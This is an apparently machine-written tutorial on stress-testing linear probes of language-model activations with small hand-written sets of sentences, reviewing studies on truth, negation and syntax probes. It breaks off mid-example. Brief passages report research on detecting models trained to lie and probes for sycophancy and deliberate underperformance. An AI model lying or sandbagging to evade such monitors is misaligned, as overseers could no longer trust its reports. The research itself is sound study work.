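# Testing linear probes on language models with small hand-written sets of clearly independent sentences

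## What a linear probe is and what independence between parts of a text means

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, usually to find out whether the model has picked up some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence is grammatical. According to Jin and Rinard (2024) in *Latent Causal Probing*, researchers usually interpret a high score as evidence that the model represents the property, but the paper also lists reasons to be careful with this interpretation.

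An easy way to check a probe for a relation between two parts of a passage is to write a few dozen passages in which the parts are clearly unrelated, confirm that other readers agree, and run the probe on them. If the probe labels most of these passages as connected, something is wrong, regardless of its score on the original test data. The exact problem depends on what a probe can compute and on what "unrelated" means.

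### From text to activations

Most current language models predict the next word of a text from the words before it. During training, a procedure compares each prediction with the word that actually came next and uses the error to adjust the model's parameters slightly, repeating this over an enormous quantity of text. Strictly speaking, the model predicts tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments. For example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*).

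A language model has a stack of layers between its input and its prediction. GPT-3 has 96. At each layer, the model computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position, called the activation. Self-attention mixes a weighted combination of the vectors at preceding positions into the current one. After several layers, an activation therefore reflects both the word at its own position and much of the preceding text. The linear probes in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) recovered the subject, verb and object of a sentence with high accuracy from the activation at the closing full stop. A full stop contains none of these, so the model must have carried the information there.

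### Training and scoring a probe

Write h for the activation at one layer and position. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by its own weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

A score above zero gives one label and a score below zero the other. Researchers usually find w and b by logistic regression. This method converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and picks the values of w and b that make the training labels as probable as possible, normally with a penalty on large weights. The language model's parameters stay fixed.

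For example, in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 ordinary sentences and made a corrupted copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a probe to tell the originals from the copies using the activation at each sentence's last token, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for choosing settings such as the layer. They then tested the probe on separate collections of sentences that people had judged for grammaticality, where it did better than the model's own probabilities. They also tested it on pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in how plausible their content is. A grammar probe should do badly on those pairs, and it did worse than the probabilities, which is some evidence that it was not simply tracking plausibility.

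We can measure success in such an experiment in two ways. Accuracy is the share of items that receive the right label, so it depends on where the cut-off is. With matched pairs, we can instead count how often the grammatical member gets the higher score, which doesn't require a cut-off. A probe with a cut-off at zero can order nearly every pair correctly and still mislabel half the items if all its scores are on the same side of zero.

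Either way, the items must be held out, or kept from the probe during training, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training items closely without learning anything general. How researchers split the items also matters. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of a model that handles both images and text, used 355 matched pairs of images and kept both members of each pair on the same side of every split, so that the probe could not succeed by recognising a scene from training. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe what can happen when held-out items share words with training items. In 2020 Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether one word names a broader category of another, as "animal" does for "dog". Its accuracy was above 90% when only the category word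 was new to it, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new. That probe had a hidden layer and so was not linear, but a linear probe can fail in the same way.

### Independence, given a context

Two parts of a passage are independent, given a context, when knowing one part does not change what one should expect of the other, once the rest is known. With A and B for what the two parts state and C for the context:

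P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

Dividing both sides by P(B | C) gives P(A | B, C) = P(A | C), which is the definition in words again.

An invented example shows why the context belongs in the formula. Ana and Ben work in the same town, where it rains on half of all days. Each decides alone whether to bring an umbrella, with probability 0.8 on a rainy day and 0.1 on a dry one. Their choices are independent given rain, so both bring one on a rainy day with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the weather isn't given, their choices are dependent. Each brings an umbrella on 45% of days, so if the choices were independent, both would bring one on about 20% of days (0.45 × 0.45), but both do on 32.5% (half of 0.64 plus half of 0.01). Seeing Ben's umbrella raises the probability that Ana has hers from 0.45 to about 0.72. The two facts are therefore independent given a passage that has already mentioned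 the rain, but dependent if the passage doesn't mention the weather.

Context can also create dependence. In an example from Jin and Rinard, the weather and a late start to the morning both affect whether an employee brings an umbrella, but neither affects the other. Knowing that it rained doesn't help predict whether she had a late start. But if we already know that she came without an umbrella, learning that it rained makes a late start more likely, because it would explain why she didn't bring one.

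People use "independent" or "unrelated" for at least three things that this formula helps to pull apart.

Two facts can be unrelated in the world, like a tap repair in Leeds and the rainfall in Peru. Neither influences the other, and nothing obvious influences both.

A premise is irrelevant to a claim if adding the premise should not change one's confidence in the claim. This depends heavily on what the passage has already established. A falling barometer is relevant to the claim that there was a storm. But if the passage has already reliably stated that a storm arrived at noon, the falling barometer adds no support to that claim, even though barometers and storms remain closely related in the world.

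Finally, two words can be statistically independent, meaning that the presence of one does not change the probability of the other. The standard measure is pointwise mutual information, log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))], which is zero when the words occur together exactly as often as expected by chance and positive for a pair like "salt" and "pepper". In *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021) used language models to estimate a version that takes the sentence into account. It measures how much more probable a word becomes when the model is given a second word in addition to the rest of the sentence. They linked the words of each sentence to maximise the total of this measure, then compared the links with the grammatical ones that linguists had marked, such as the link between a verb and its subject. At best, about half of the links matched, which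 was about as good as linking every word to its neighbour. Grammatical links are a different relation from the one at issue here, but the result is still a reason not to assume that word statistics will match a relation that people annotate.

The running example below concerns independence of content, given the rest of the passage. Two sentences about a doctor and a nurse who live in different centuries and never affect each other count as independent, even though the words "doctor" and "nurse" often appear together in print. Word statistics could therefore mislead the probe.

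### What a weighted sum can compute about two words

Suppose the probe must classify a pair of marked words, with activations h₁ and h₂. The simplest arrangement joins the two vectors end to end and trains a linear probe on the result. Its score is

w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + b

The probe's score is a constant plus a separate contribution from each word, with no term that depends on both words. For example, "key" belongs with "lock" and "cork" with "bottle", but "key" does not belong with "bottle", nor "cork" with "lock". If each word had a fixed activation regardless of its partner, the two matching pairs would have the same total score as the two mismatched pairs, because both totals contain each word once and the constant twice. The matching pairs could not then both score above zero while the mismatched pairs both scored below it, so any choice of weights would misclassify at least one pair. Subtracting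 one vector from the other, or averaging the activations over all positions as *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* does, would not solve this, because a linear score on either result is still a sum of separate contributions.

A bilinear probe does bring the words together. Its score is h₁ᵀWh₂, which multiplies every number in h₁ by every number in h₂ and weights the products. If some number in the first activation is +1 for "key" and −1 for "cork", and some number in the second is +1 for "lock" and −1 for "bottle", their product is +1 for both good pairs and −1 for both bad ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a probe of this kind for grammatical links. *More Room for Language* (2024) puts the two kinds of term side by side, in a score of the form

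h₁ᵀUh₂ + u·h₁ + v·h₂ + b

and striking out the first term leaves the plain sum. Cao and colleagues argue for the bilinear form, and suspect that some earlier studies failed to find general relations between words partly because of how they joined or subtracted the vectors.

Researchers use the word "linear" loosely. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) examines a structural probe that applies a linear map B to the difference between two words' activations and then takes the squared length, ‖B(h₁ − h₂)‖². Expanding this gives the term −2(Bh₁)·(Bh₂), so the probe does compare the words, even though the field classifies it as linear probing.

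The disadvantage of the bilinear form is that the probe could learn for itself which words go together, from activations that do little more than identify each word. A high score would then be weaker evidence about the language model. With 4,096 numbers per activation, W has nearly 17 million weights, compared with 8,192 for the plain sum. The plain sum cannot learn which words go together, so if it really separates related pairs from unrelated ones, the model must have combined the words already.

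That is possible because activations are not in fact fixed. The activation at "lock" after "key" differs from the activation at "lock" after "cork", and if the difference includes some direction that goes with "fits something earlier", the weights w₂ can pick it up. In a left-to-right model it has to be the later position. When the model computes h₁ it has not yet processed the second word, so h₁ is the same whatever follows, and w₁·h₁ can only contribute information about the first word and the text before it. The position of the second word can carry the relation, and so can any position after it, including the full stop. (Models such as BERT, which process a whole sentence in both directions, are free of this restriction.)

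Whether a model's activations record this kind of information is an empirical question. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial sequences that five hidden processes generated in parallel. When the processes were independent given the tokens, the trained models' activations represented each process in its own set of directions. This took about 10 dimensions in total, whereas a joint representation of all five would have taken 242. So independence in the training data can detectably affect how a model arranges its activations, but that effect is a pattern across many contexts. A probe for dependence needs a quantity within a single activation that is high when two parts of the passage depend on each other and low when they don't. Representing the processes separately does not guarantee that such a quantity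 exists.

### Why a high held-out score is ambiguous

A linear probe can score well on pairs of words for two reasons. The model may have computed the relation between the words, and the probe detects the result. Or the probe may use a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data, without detecting the relation itself. Linear probes can easily use shortcuts because a plain sum can combine separate tendencies, such as how often each word belongs to a dependent pair in the corpus.

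Activations certainly carry surface features of a text, such as which words it contains and how close together they are. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that only memorising individual words could help, and a linear probe still got 71.2% right, compared with 97.2% for real parts of speech. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes are more likely to link two words the nearer they are in a sentence. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests score near 100% on data like their training data, but far lower on other collections. The paper suggests that surface patterns may be the cause, and compares the probes with a text-only baseline, a classifier trained on the words without activations, to show how far surface features go.

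Held-out data cannot show whether a probe detects dependence or relies on a shortcut such as distance. Suppose that in a corpus 90% of the dependent pairs are close together and 90% of the independent pairs are far apart. A probe that responded only to distance would misclassify 10% of held-out items in each class, and so would a probe that detected dependence but failed on one item in ten. The held-out items come from the same source as the training items and contain the same shortcut, so a larger held-out set would only measure the error rate more precisely. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, relays the general warning that data sets are imperfect proxies for the tasks they represent. He also points out that even a probe that detects the right property does not show that the model uses it. Testing that requires intervening on the activations.

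We can tell the two routes apart by testing the probe on items for which the shortcut and the property lead to different answers. We will call a collection of such items a "stress set". It is a small hand-written set of passages whose right answers are clear to people, used only to test a probe and never to train it. The term is for convenience, as the procedure is not an established method with its own name. Each independent passage in the set needs a matching dependent passage, worded as similarly as possible, in which the two marked parts do depend on each other. Without the dependent passages, a probe that always output "independent" would get a perfect score.

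We will use one invented example throughout. A team trains a linear probe on a large human-labelled corpus to classify whether two marked words in a passage depend on each other. The probe errs on 10% of held-out items in each class. The team then runs it on 12 independent passages and 12 matched dependent ones. At the held-out error rate, we would expect about one mistake in each group. The probe makes one mistake on the dependent passages, but it labels 8 of the 12 independent ones "dependent". It scores the dependent passage higher than its independent partner in 9 of the 12 pairs.

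## Published tests in which clear cases counted against a probe

No published study appears to have trained a probe to classify whether two parts of a text depend on each other and then tested it on hand-written independent sentences. Hoover and colleagues measured dependence between words, but they took it directly from a model's predictions, without a probe. Researchers have tested other probes, mostly for truth or grammar, on items with supposedly obvious answers, and the probes usually did worse on these items than their held-out scores suggested. These results are weaker evidence against a probe when the items are less clear than they look, as some are.

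### Premises that should not matter

The experiment most similar to the running example is in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024). It concerns truth probes, which output a probability that a statement is true. When a premise comes before the statement, this probability should rise if the premise supports the statement, fall if the premise contradicts it, and stay the same if the premise is irrelevant.

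The team trained linear probes on four models: the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions). The statements came from two existing collections, SNLI and EntailmentBank. SNLI pairs picture captions with further claims. A typical prompt gave "Four children are playing in some water" as a correct description of a picture, followed by the statement that it was correct to say "The children are wet". EntailmentBank contains school science questions and facts that support the answers. The probe used the activation at the final "correct" or "incorrect", and the researchers combined its outputs for the two versions of each item into one probability.

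They then spoiled the premises in two ways. One was to replace the letters with random ones, which turned a caption into something like "C okw dlhktsj wn z cdplx". The other was to substitute a real sentence from elsewhere. For SNLI this was the caption of another picture, and for EntailmentBank it was one of the "distractor" facts that come with the collection. To put the effects on a common scale, they divided the shift after a spoiled premise by the shift after the original one:

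error = |p(H after spoiled premise) − p(H alone)| / |p(H after original premise) − p(H alone)|

Here H is the statement. The error is 0 if the spoiled premise has no effect, and 1 if it moves the probe's output as far as the original premise did. These are the results for logistic regression probes on the smaller Llama model, each at the layer where it was most accurate:

| Data | Premises in the probe's training data | Layer | Accuracy | Error, random letters | Error, unrelated sentence |
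|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | No | 16 | 93% | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| EntailmentBank | Yes | 18 | 96% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| SNLI | No | 15 | 84% | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| SNLI | Yes | 21 | 94% | 0.57 | 0.72 |

So a probe with 93% accuracy responded to gibberish about as strongly as to a relevant fact. Training on items with premises reduced the errors, but they stayed above 0.5. A simpler method, based on the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences, had somewhat lower errors on EntailmentBank when trained without premises (0.68 and 0.79). The larger Llama model was not consistently better. Its logistic regression probe, also trained without premises, had an error of 1.80 for random letters on EntailmentBank. Moving that probe from layer 17 to layer 9 cut the error to 1.04, but accuracy fell from 93% to 63%. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was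 both more accurate than chance and unaffected by the premises.

The errors are ratios, and the denominator is how far the original premise moved the probe. When that premise barely moved the probe, the error can be enormous, so the researchers trimmed the extreme values before averaging. For the probe with 96% accuracy, a supporting premise raised the average output from 0.50 to 0.92. If the average error applied to an average item, random letters would shift the output by about 0.22, which is a lot for a string with no meaning.

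The "unrelated" sentences are a bigger problem, because many of them are relevant. One EntailmentBank question is about why fog reduces visibility. The correct answer is that water droplets scatter light, and one of the distractors is "Clouds / dusts block visible light." In the SNLI items, the prompt presents both sentences as descriptions of the same picture. One swapped caption describes children standing outside a building, and the claim after it is "the men are at the restaurant eating". If the caption is correct, the claim is probably false, so a good probe should lower its output, but the error score would count this as a mistake.

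Random letters don't have this problem. They produce a lower error than swapped captions in both SNLI rows, as we would expect if part of the response to the captions was reasonable. But the error is still over half the effect of a relevant premise, so the finding holds in a weaker form. That finding may not apply to ordinary independent sentences, since random letters are very unlike the text these models and probes learned from.

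Schouten and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to context, including context that should have no bearing on the truth. In the larger Llama model, they also shifted the activations of the premises along the direction that a probe had found, at layers 8 to 14. The probability of the following statement then changed as it should, by up to about ten percentage points for supported statements. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how the model combines the sentences, and some of the sensitivity to irrelevant text may come from the model rather than the probes. To separate these possibilities, they suggest building a probe for the relation between two sentences, which would be close to the probe in the running example.

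### Negated statements

Negation is an even simpler test for a truth probe. Anyone who knows whether "The earth orbits the sun" is true also knows whether "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" is. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) negated statements about science and about companies, then ran truth probes on the negated versions.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe design by Azaria and Mitchell and applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30B. The probes were small neural networks with four layers, so they were not linear. The training data consisted of thousands of true and false statements on subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and each probe was tested on a subject left out of its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann trained ten probes for each setting and kept the best. At three late layers of the model, the probes classified 81% to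 83% of scientific facts correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the negated facts. For statements about companies, negation lowered accuracy from 72% to 77% down to 43% to 56%.

About half of the negated statements were true, so an accuracy of 40% is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would do even worse, because it would give a statement and its negation the same label and so be right about exactly one of them. If it were 82% accurate on the original facts, it would be about 18% accurate on the negations. Negation therefore changed some of the probe's labels, but far from all of them.

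When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific facts and 550 negated company statements to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They conclude that the probes had probably learned some other property that correlates with truth in the training data, and list candidates such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". This seems right for these probes, but a better probe might still find a representation of truth in the same activations.

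The same paper tests Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. CCS takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

on average over many such pairs. The first term is small when the two probabilities sum to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. The hope is that a probe with these properties will separate true statements from false ones. But a probe can also reach a perfect score by outputting 1 for every statement without "not" and 0 for every statement with it, whatever the facts are.

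Burns and colleagues tried to close this loophole by normalising the activations of each group separately, but this didn't work on Levinstein and Herrmann's data. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for negated ones, and it classified 55% of statements correctly. At the eighth layer from the end, the probe satisfied the formula in some other way, and its accuracy was 50%. Linear CCS probes did about as badly, with accuracies of 53% to 56%.

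Later work is more favourable to truth probes. *Truth is Universal* starts from the failure on negations and proposes a new classifier, which separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95%. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings* (2025) reports that, with enough training, language models slowly acquire a truth dimension that doesn't depend on particular words. If so, some earlier probes may have failed because of the models researchers chose.

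*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026), presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is the most direct follow-up. It tests linear probes, with controls, against four criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein had since proposed for belief-like representations. In large models, the probes tracked truth well (accuracy), and pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the model's behaviour (use). Training on diverse data gave directions that worked across subjects (uniformity). Results were only moderate for coherence, which is roughly whether the outputs for logically related statements fit together. Because the negation test is a test of coherence, these findings weaken the 2023 result but do not overturn it.

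In lie detection, too, good performance on one kind of test item was a poor guide to performance on another. *Did You Lie?* tests detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to lie. For detectors that use activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, where guessing gives 0.5) fell from 0.81–0.85 on the prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on the trained liars. According to a summary published by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, detection of prompted lies improved with model capability across 31 models.

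### Grammar without meaning

Syntax probes raise a similar worry, because in ordinary text the meanings of words reveal much of the grammar. Someone who had only the words "dog", "bone" and "chewed" could guess which was the subject. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed these clues by generating "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, which are grammatical but have no sensible meaning. An invented example is "The plonty sharbs were grolling a mive". A reader can tell that "sharbs" is the subject without knowing what the word means.

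Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained two kinds of probe on normal text, using activations from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and measured the share of grammatical links they recovered in normal and nonsense sentences. Every combination of probe and model did worse on the nonsense sentences, and one kind of probe lost 15.4 percentage points on average. The researchers conclude that cues from meaning had helped the probes, so a high score on normal text overstates how much syntax they detect. The probes still beat simple baselines in most settings, though for one probe on BERT the lead shrank by 53%. The researchers raise but don't settle the question of how high a probe of real syntax should score, which determines whether these results count as a pass or a failure.

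The drop may also occur because the language model learned from ordinary text and represents grammar less well when a sentence makes no sense. The probe would then be correctly detecting a weakness in the model.

Diego-Simón and colleagues report a seemingly conflicting result. They measured the surprisal of each word in ordinary sentences, defined as −log p(word | preceding words), which is high for words the model did not predict. Their probes recovered links between surprising words about as well as links between predictable ones. They therefore suggest that such probes should work better on nonsense than on long or deeply nested sentences.

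However, they did not test nonsense sentences, and a surprising word is still a familiar word. If "trombone" turns up where a reader expects "sandwich", it is still a common noun in the model's training data, unlike a made-up word such as "sharb". Surprisal also varies within meaningful sentences, so it is a weak guide to what happens when a whole sentence is meaningless. The direct test by Hall Maudslay and Cotterell should count for more there.

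The clearer finding from Diego-Simón and colleagues is that distance and deep nesting limited their probes. They trained the probes on English web text with hand-marked grammar and tested them partly on 80,000 sentences they generated from small grammars. Some of these had adverbs as padding between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of only three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale. At the deepest level of nesting in the natural sentences, the probes were about as accurate as the raw activations without any probe.

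The probe could make errors even on a short sentence if a second noun came between the subject and the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the subject is "keys", but "cabinet" is closer to the verb. On sentences of this type, the probe tended to connect the verb to both nouns, and it produced more wrong analyses than right ones. This is a clear case because no competent reader thinks "are big" describes the cabinet.

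Diego-Simón and colleagues suspect that the probes' errors come from the training corpus, in which a large share of the links join neighbouring words, so a probe trained on it can do well by favouring close pairs. They also allow that the model may represent syntax imperfectly, or in a way that no linear probe can capture. In partial defence of the probes, they point out that the probes beat raw activations overall and did far better than a baseline that relies on distance alone. The probes' errors also resemble those of people, who make more mistakes when a second noun interferes with agreement, although the researchers call this resemblance superficial.

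### The one link that decides a sentence

"The guests who conceal every waiter donate" is grammatical, but it wouldn't be with "donates" at the end, because the verb must agree with "guests". A probe could miss the link between "guests" and the verb but recover every other link in the sentence, so an average over all the links can hide the error.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes recover such links, and whether recovering them is associated with the model getting the sentence right. They used 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters and sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable sentence and one that differs from it by a single grammatical error. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. They trained three types of syntax probe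 on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus, and ran them on the acceptable sentences.

For each pair in four especially difficult sets, the researchers picked out the link that seemed to decide the pair. They then compared whether the probe found that link with whether the model got the pair right. The two outcomes matched in 40% to 60% of pairs, depending on the model.

This match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model and the probe each succeed. Suppose the model gets 80% of pairs right and the probe finds the deciding link in half of the sentences. Even if the two outcomes were unrelated, they would match in 50% of pairs (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5). The reported range is around what unrelated outcomes could produce, so it is little evidence that the probe's success on the link predicts the model's success on the pair.

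In the broader comparison across the 32 models, higher probe scores also did not significantly predict higher accuracy on BLiMP as a whole. The relationship was significant for only one of the benchmark's 13 grammatical phenomena, agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. A control probe, trained to recover similarities between word meanings rather than syntax, predicted accuracy on that phenomenon about as well, so Agarwal and colleagues think the relationship is probably spurious. They conclude that probes do not reliably reveal a model's knowledge of syntax, and recommend tests of behaviour as the standard.

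This result counts less directly against the probes than the others do. A probe is meant to recover grammatical links, and these probes scored overall in about the same range on BLiMP as on their own test data, despite the change from human writing to template sentences. A model could also choose "donate" without a full grammatical analysis, for example by keeping track of whether the subject is plural. In that case, even a perfect syntax probe would fail to predict the model's choices. The missed links still need explaining. "Waiter" is right next to the verb in the example, just as "cabinet" was, so the preference for close pairs may be responsible here too, but the match rates alone aren't enough to determine whether it is.

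### A login test that a probe mostly passed

Clear cases can also count in a probe's favour. In an informal experiment posted online, researchers simulated about 4,000 sessions on a login page and ran the transcripts through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Three failed logins lock the account, and logging out resets the count of failures. A session is always in one of six states, such as "logged in", "locked" or "two failures". The transcripts don't include the state, so the model can only infer it from the events. The researchers trained a linear probe to classify the state from the model's activations, using separate sessions for training and testing.

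The probe was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common state. But much of that accuracy could come from detecting which events are present without following their order. For example, if a session contains three failed logins and nothing else, the account is locked, and a probe could learn this from the events alone.

To test for this, the researchers picked out the positions where the same events in a different order would lead to a different state. For instance, a login followed by a logout leaves the user logged out, while the reverse order leaves the user logged in. A method that only counts how often each event occurs can be right at most 60.4% of the time on these positions. The probe was right 80.8% of the time, so the activations must have carried some information about order, and the probe must have used it.

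The probe did much worse at counting. When the researchers kept only the ambiguous positions where the state was "two failures" or "locked", and restricted the probe to those two answers, it was right 50.8% of the time. With the rules stated in the prompt, it reached only 56%. Right after a failed login, the probe identified "two failures" correctly 82% of the time. This fell to 34% after two to four uneventful turns and 10% after five to eight, mostly because the probe predicted "locked" instead. Over the same turns, accuracy on locked accounts rose from 59% to as high as 96%. The probe was increasingly predicting "locked" whether or not the account was locked, so the late results for locked accounts alone would overstate its ability to detect them.

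This result comes from one small model in one artificial setting and may not hold elsewhere. Still, the ambiguous positions serve as a stress set. They provide good evidence against one shortcut and revealed a failure that was not apparent from the overall score of 88.6%.

### How researchers made the test items

None of these test sets was both small and hand-written:

| Test | Items | How researchers made them |
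|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant premises (Schouten and colleagues) | Captions and science facts from existing collections | Random letters or swapped sentences, inside a fixed template |
| Negated statements (Levinstein and Herrmann) | Negations of existing statements, including 550 about companies | Conversion of larger sets that came partly from tables and ChatGPT |
| Nonsense sentences (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell) | A new corpus of grammatical nonsense | Generation |
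| Distance and depth (Diego-Simón and colleagues) | 80,000 sentences | Generation from small grammars and a shared vocabulary |
| Deciding links (Agarwal and colleagues) | Four BLiMP sets of 1,000 pairs each | Templates |
| Login sessions | About 4,000 sessions | Simulation |

The large sets can measure a drop of 15 percentage points fairly precisely, which a dozen sentences can't. But thousands of items are hard to check one at a time, and mistakes get through. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the science statements they reused include the claim that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. The swapped captions are worse because the fault is in the procedure and can affect a large share of the items. Someone writing a dozen of them by hand would probably have noticed that a single picture was supposed to show both children outside a building and men eating in a restaurant.

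## Writing the sentences

Writing a dozen pairs of passages takes an afternoon. The pairs test the probe only if a probe that tracks dependence would give different answers from one that tracks some other feature that could explain its score. This design comes from tests of complete language systems. Researchers suspected that these systems scored well for the wrong reasons, so they wrote items on which a system relying on those reasons would make mistakes.

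### Two earlier designs

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied systems that decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right with the crude rule of answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. But the rule also gives "yes" when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

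The researchers built a test set called HANS around three such rules. The first is the word-overlap rule above. The second treats any unbroken run of words from the first sentence as implied by it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The third does the same for any complete grammatical unit, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". For each rule, they wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, then generated 1,000 items from each template, for a total of 30,000.

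They then tested four systems, including one based on BERT, a leading model at the time. All four had scored well on held-out items from their training collection, MNLI. On HANS, they were almost always right where the crude rules work. Where the rules fail, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Because HANS includes both kinds of item, we can tell that the systems were answering "yes" to nearly everything, not just confused by the sentences.

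In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to existing test items, usually so that the right answer changed. They created 150 to 994 new items for each of ten datasets. Systems at or near the state of the art scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited items. They also counted how often a system was right on every version of an item, including the original.

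A grammar parser did poorly by this stricter count. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser was right on both versions of such sentences only 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues infer that it was biased towards one of the two words and rarely changed its answer when the rest of the phrase changed. A probe that adds up separate contributions from two words could fail in much the same way.

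Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can show that a system is flawed but not that it is sound, because nobody can write every possible variant of an item. The same is true of a stress set.

### Stating the claim

The first step is to write down exactly what the probe is supposed to detect. "The model represents dependence" is too vague to test. A testable version for the invented running example might be "In short English passages about everyday events, the probe's score is above zero if the content of the two marked words is dependent, given the rest of the passage, and below zero otherwise." If the claim is only that dependent passages score higher than independent ones, the cut-off at zero doesn't matter and the test should compare scores within pairs.

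Writing down what the claim excludes also helps. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) limit "truth" to the truth of factual statements and list things they do not mean by it, such as giving a correct answer to a question or following an instruction to answer wrongly. A claim about dependence might exclude sentences that merely share a topic or that a writer has put side by side for contrast.

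If the people who labelled the training corpus were told to mark any two events in the same story as dependent, a probe that classifies two separate coin tosses as dependent has learned its task correctly. The stress set would then show that the corpus labels mark something other than independence as defined here.

The sentences should also be limited to the kind of text the claim covers. Gardner and colleagues advise keeping contrast sets close to the phenomena in the original data, since their purpose is to check what the dataset is already meant to test. A probe trained only on legal judgments could fail on sentences about coin tosses simply because its training data contained nothing like them.

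### Listing the shortcuts

The next step is to list every feature that might go with the label in the training corpus. For dependence, the obvious candidates are:

- a shared topic
- repeated words
- closeness of the two marked words
- parallel sentence form
- a connective such as "because"
- the length of the passage

Counting these features in the corpus is better than guessing. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 items in MNLI that fit the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. The 261 were weaker evidence against the rule than they seem, because 133 of them had a negation in the first sentence only, so a system could keep the rule and add an exception for "not". Likewise, if 90% of passages with "because" in the invented corpus are dependent, the team should check whether the other 10% have something in common.

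Closeness deserves a place on the list because, as Diego-Simón and colleagues found, grammar probes favour nearby words. Give-away wording is another candidate. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for behaviours such as sycophancy and deliberate underperformance. When the researchers removed text that gave the behaviour away, such as the model's written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. (AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, here on a scale of 0 to 100.)

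A probe can also use the marked words themselves as a shortcut, by memorizing their labels from the training data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets commonly used to test probes. They found that the share of test items that also appeared in the training data with only one label ranged from 3% in a dataset of relations between nouns to 98% in one for parts of speech.

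To see whether these items had affected results, they compared probes on trained language models with probes on untrained copies, which had the same design but random parameters. After they removed the memorisable items from the dataset with 98%, a linear probe scored 82% on trained BERT and 17% on the untrained copy. The memorisable items had therefore obscured a large advantage for the trained model.

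The results were less encouraging for the task closest to the running example, deciding whether a grammatical link joins two words. Without the memorisable items, a linear probe on trained BERT got 67% on one corpus and 64% on another, compared with 63% on both for the untrained copy. The probe averaged the two words' activations, so part of the problem may be that an average cannot compare them. A probe with a hidden layer had a lead of about seven points on both corpora.

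The team should therefore search the corpus for each pair of marked words it plans to use. If the pair "heads" and "tails" appears there many times, always labeled "dependent", a probe could classify the dependent passage correctly without detecting anything about the bet it describes.

### Making the shortcuts point the wrong way

Each independent passage should contain features that usually go with dependence. Here is an invented one, with the marked words in italics:

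"Anna tossed her coin and got *heads*. Ben tossed his coin and got *tails*."

The two sentences share a topic, most of their words and their grammatical form, but the tosses are independent. For fair coins, the probability that Ben gets tails is one half whether or not we know Anna's result. The matched passage describes a bet on one coin:

"Anna bet on one side of the coin, *heads*. Ben bet on the other side, *tails*."

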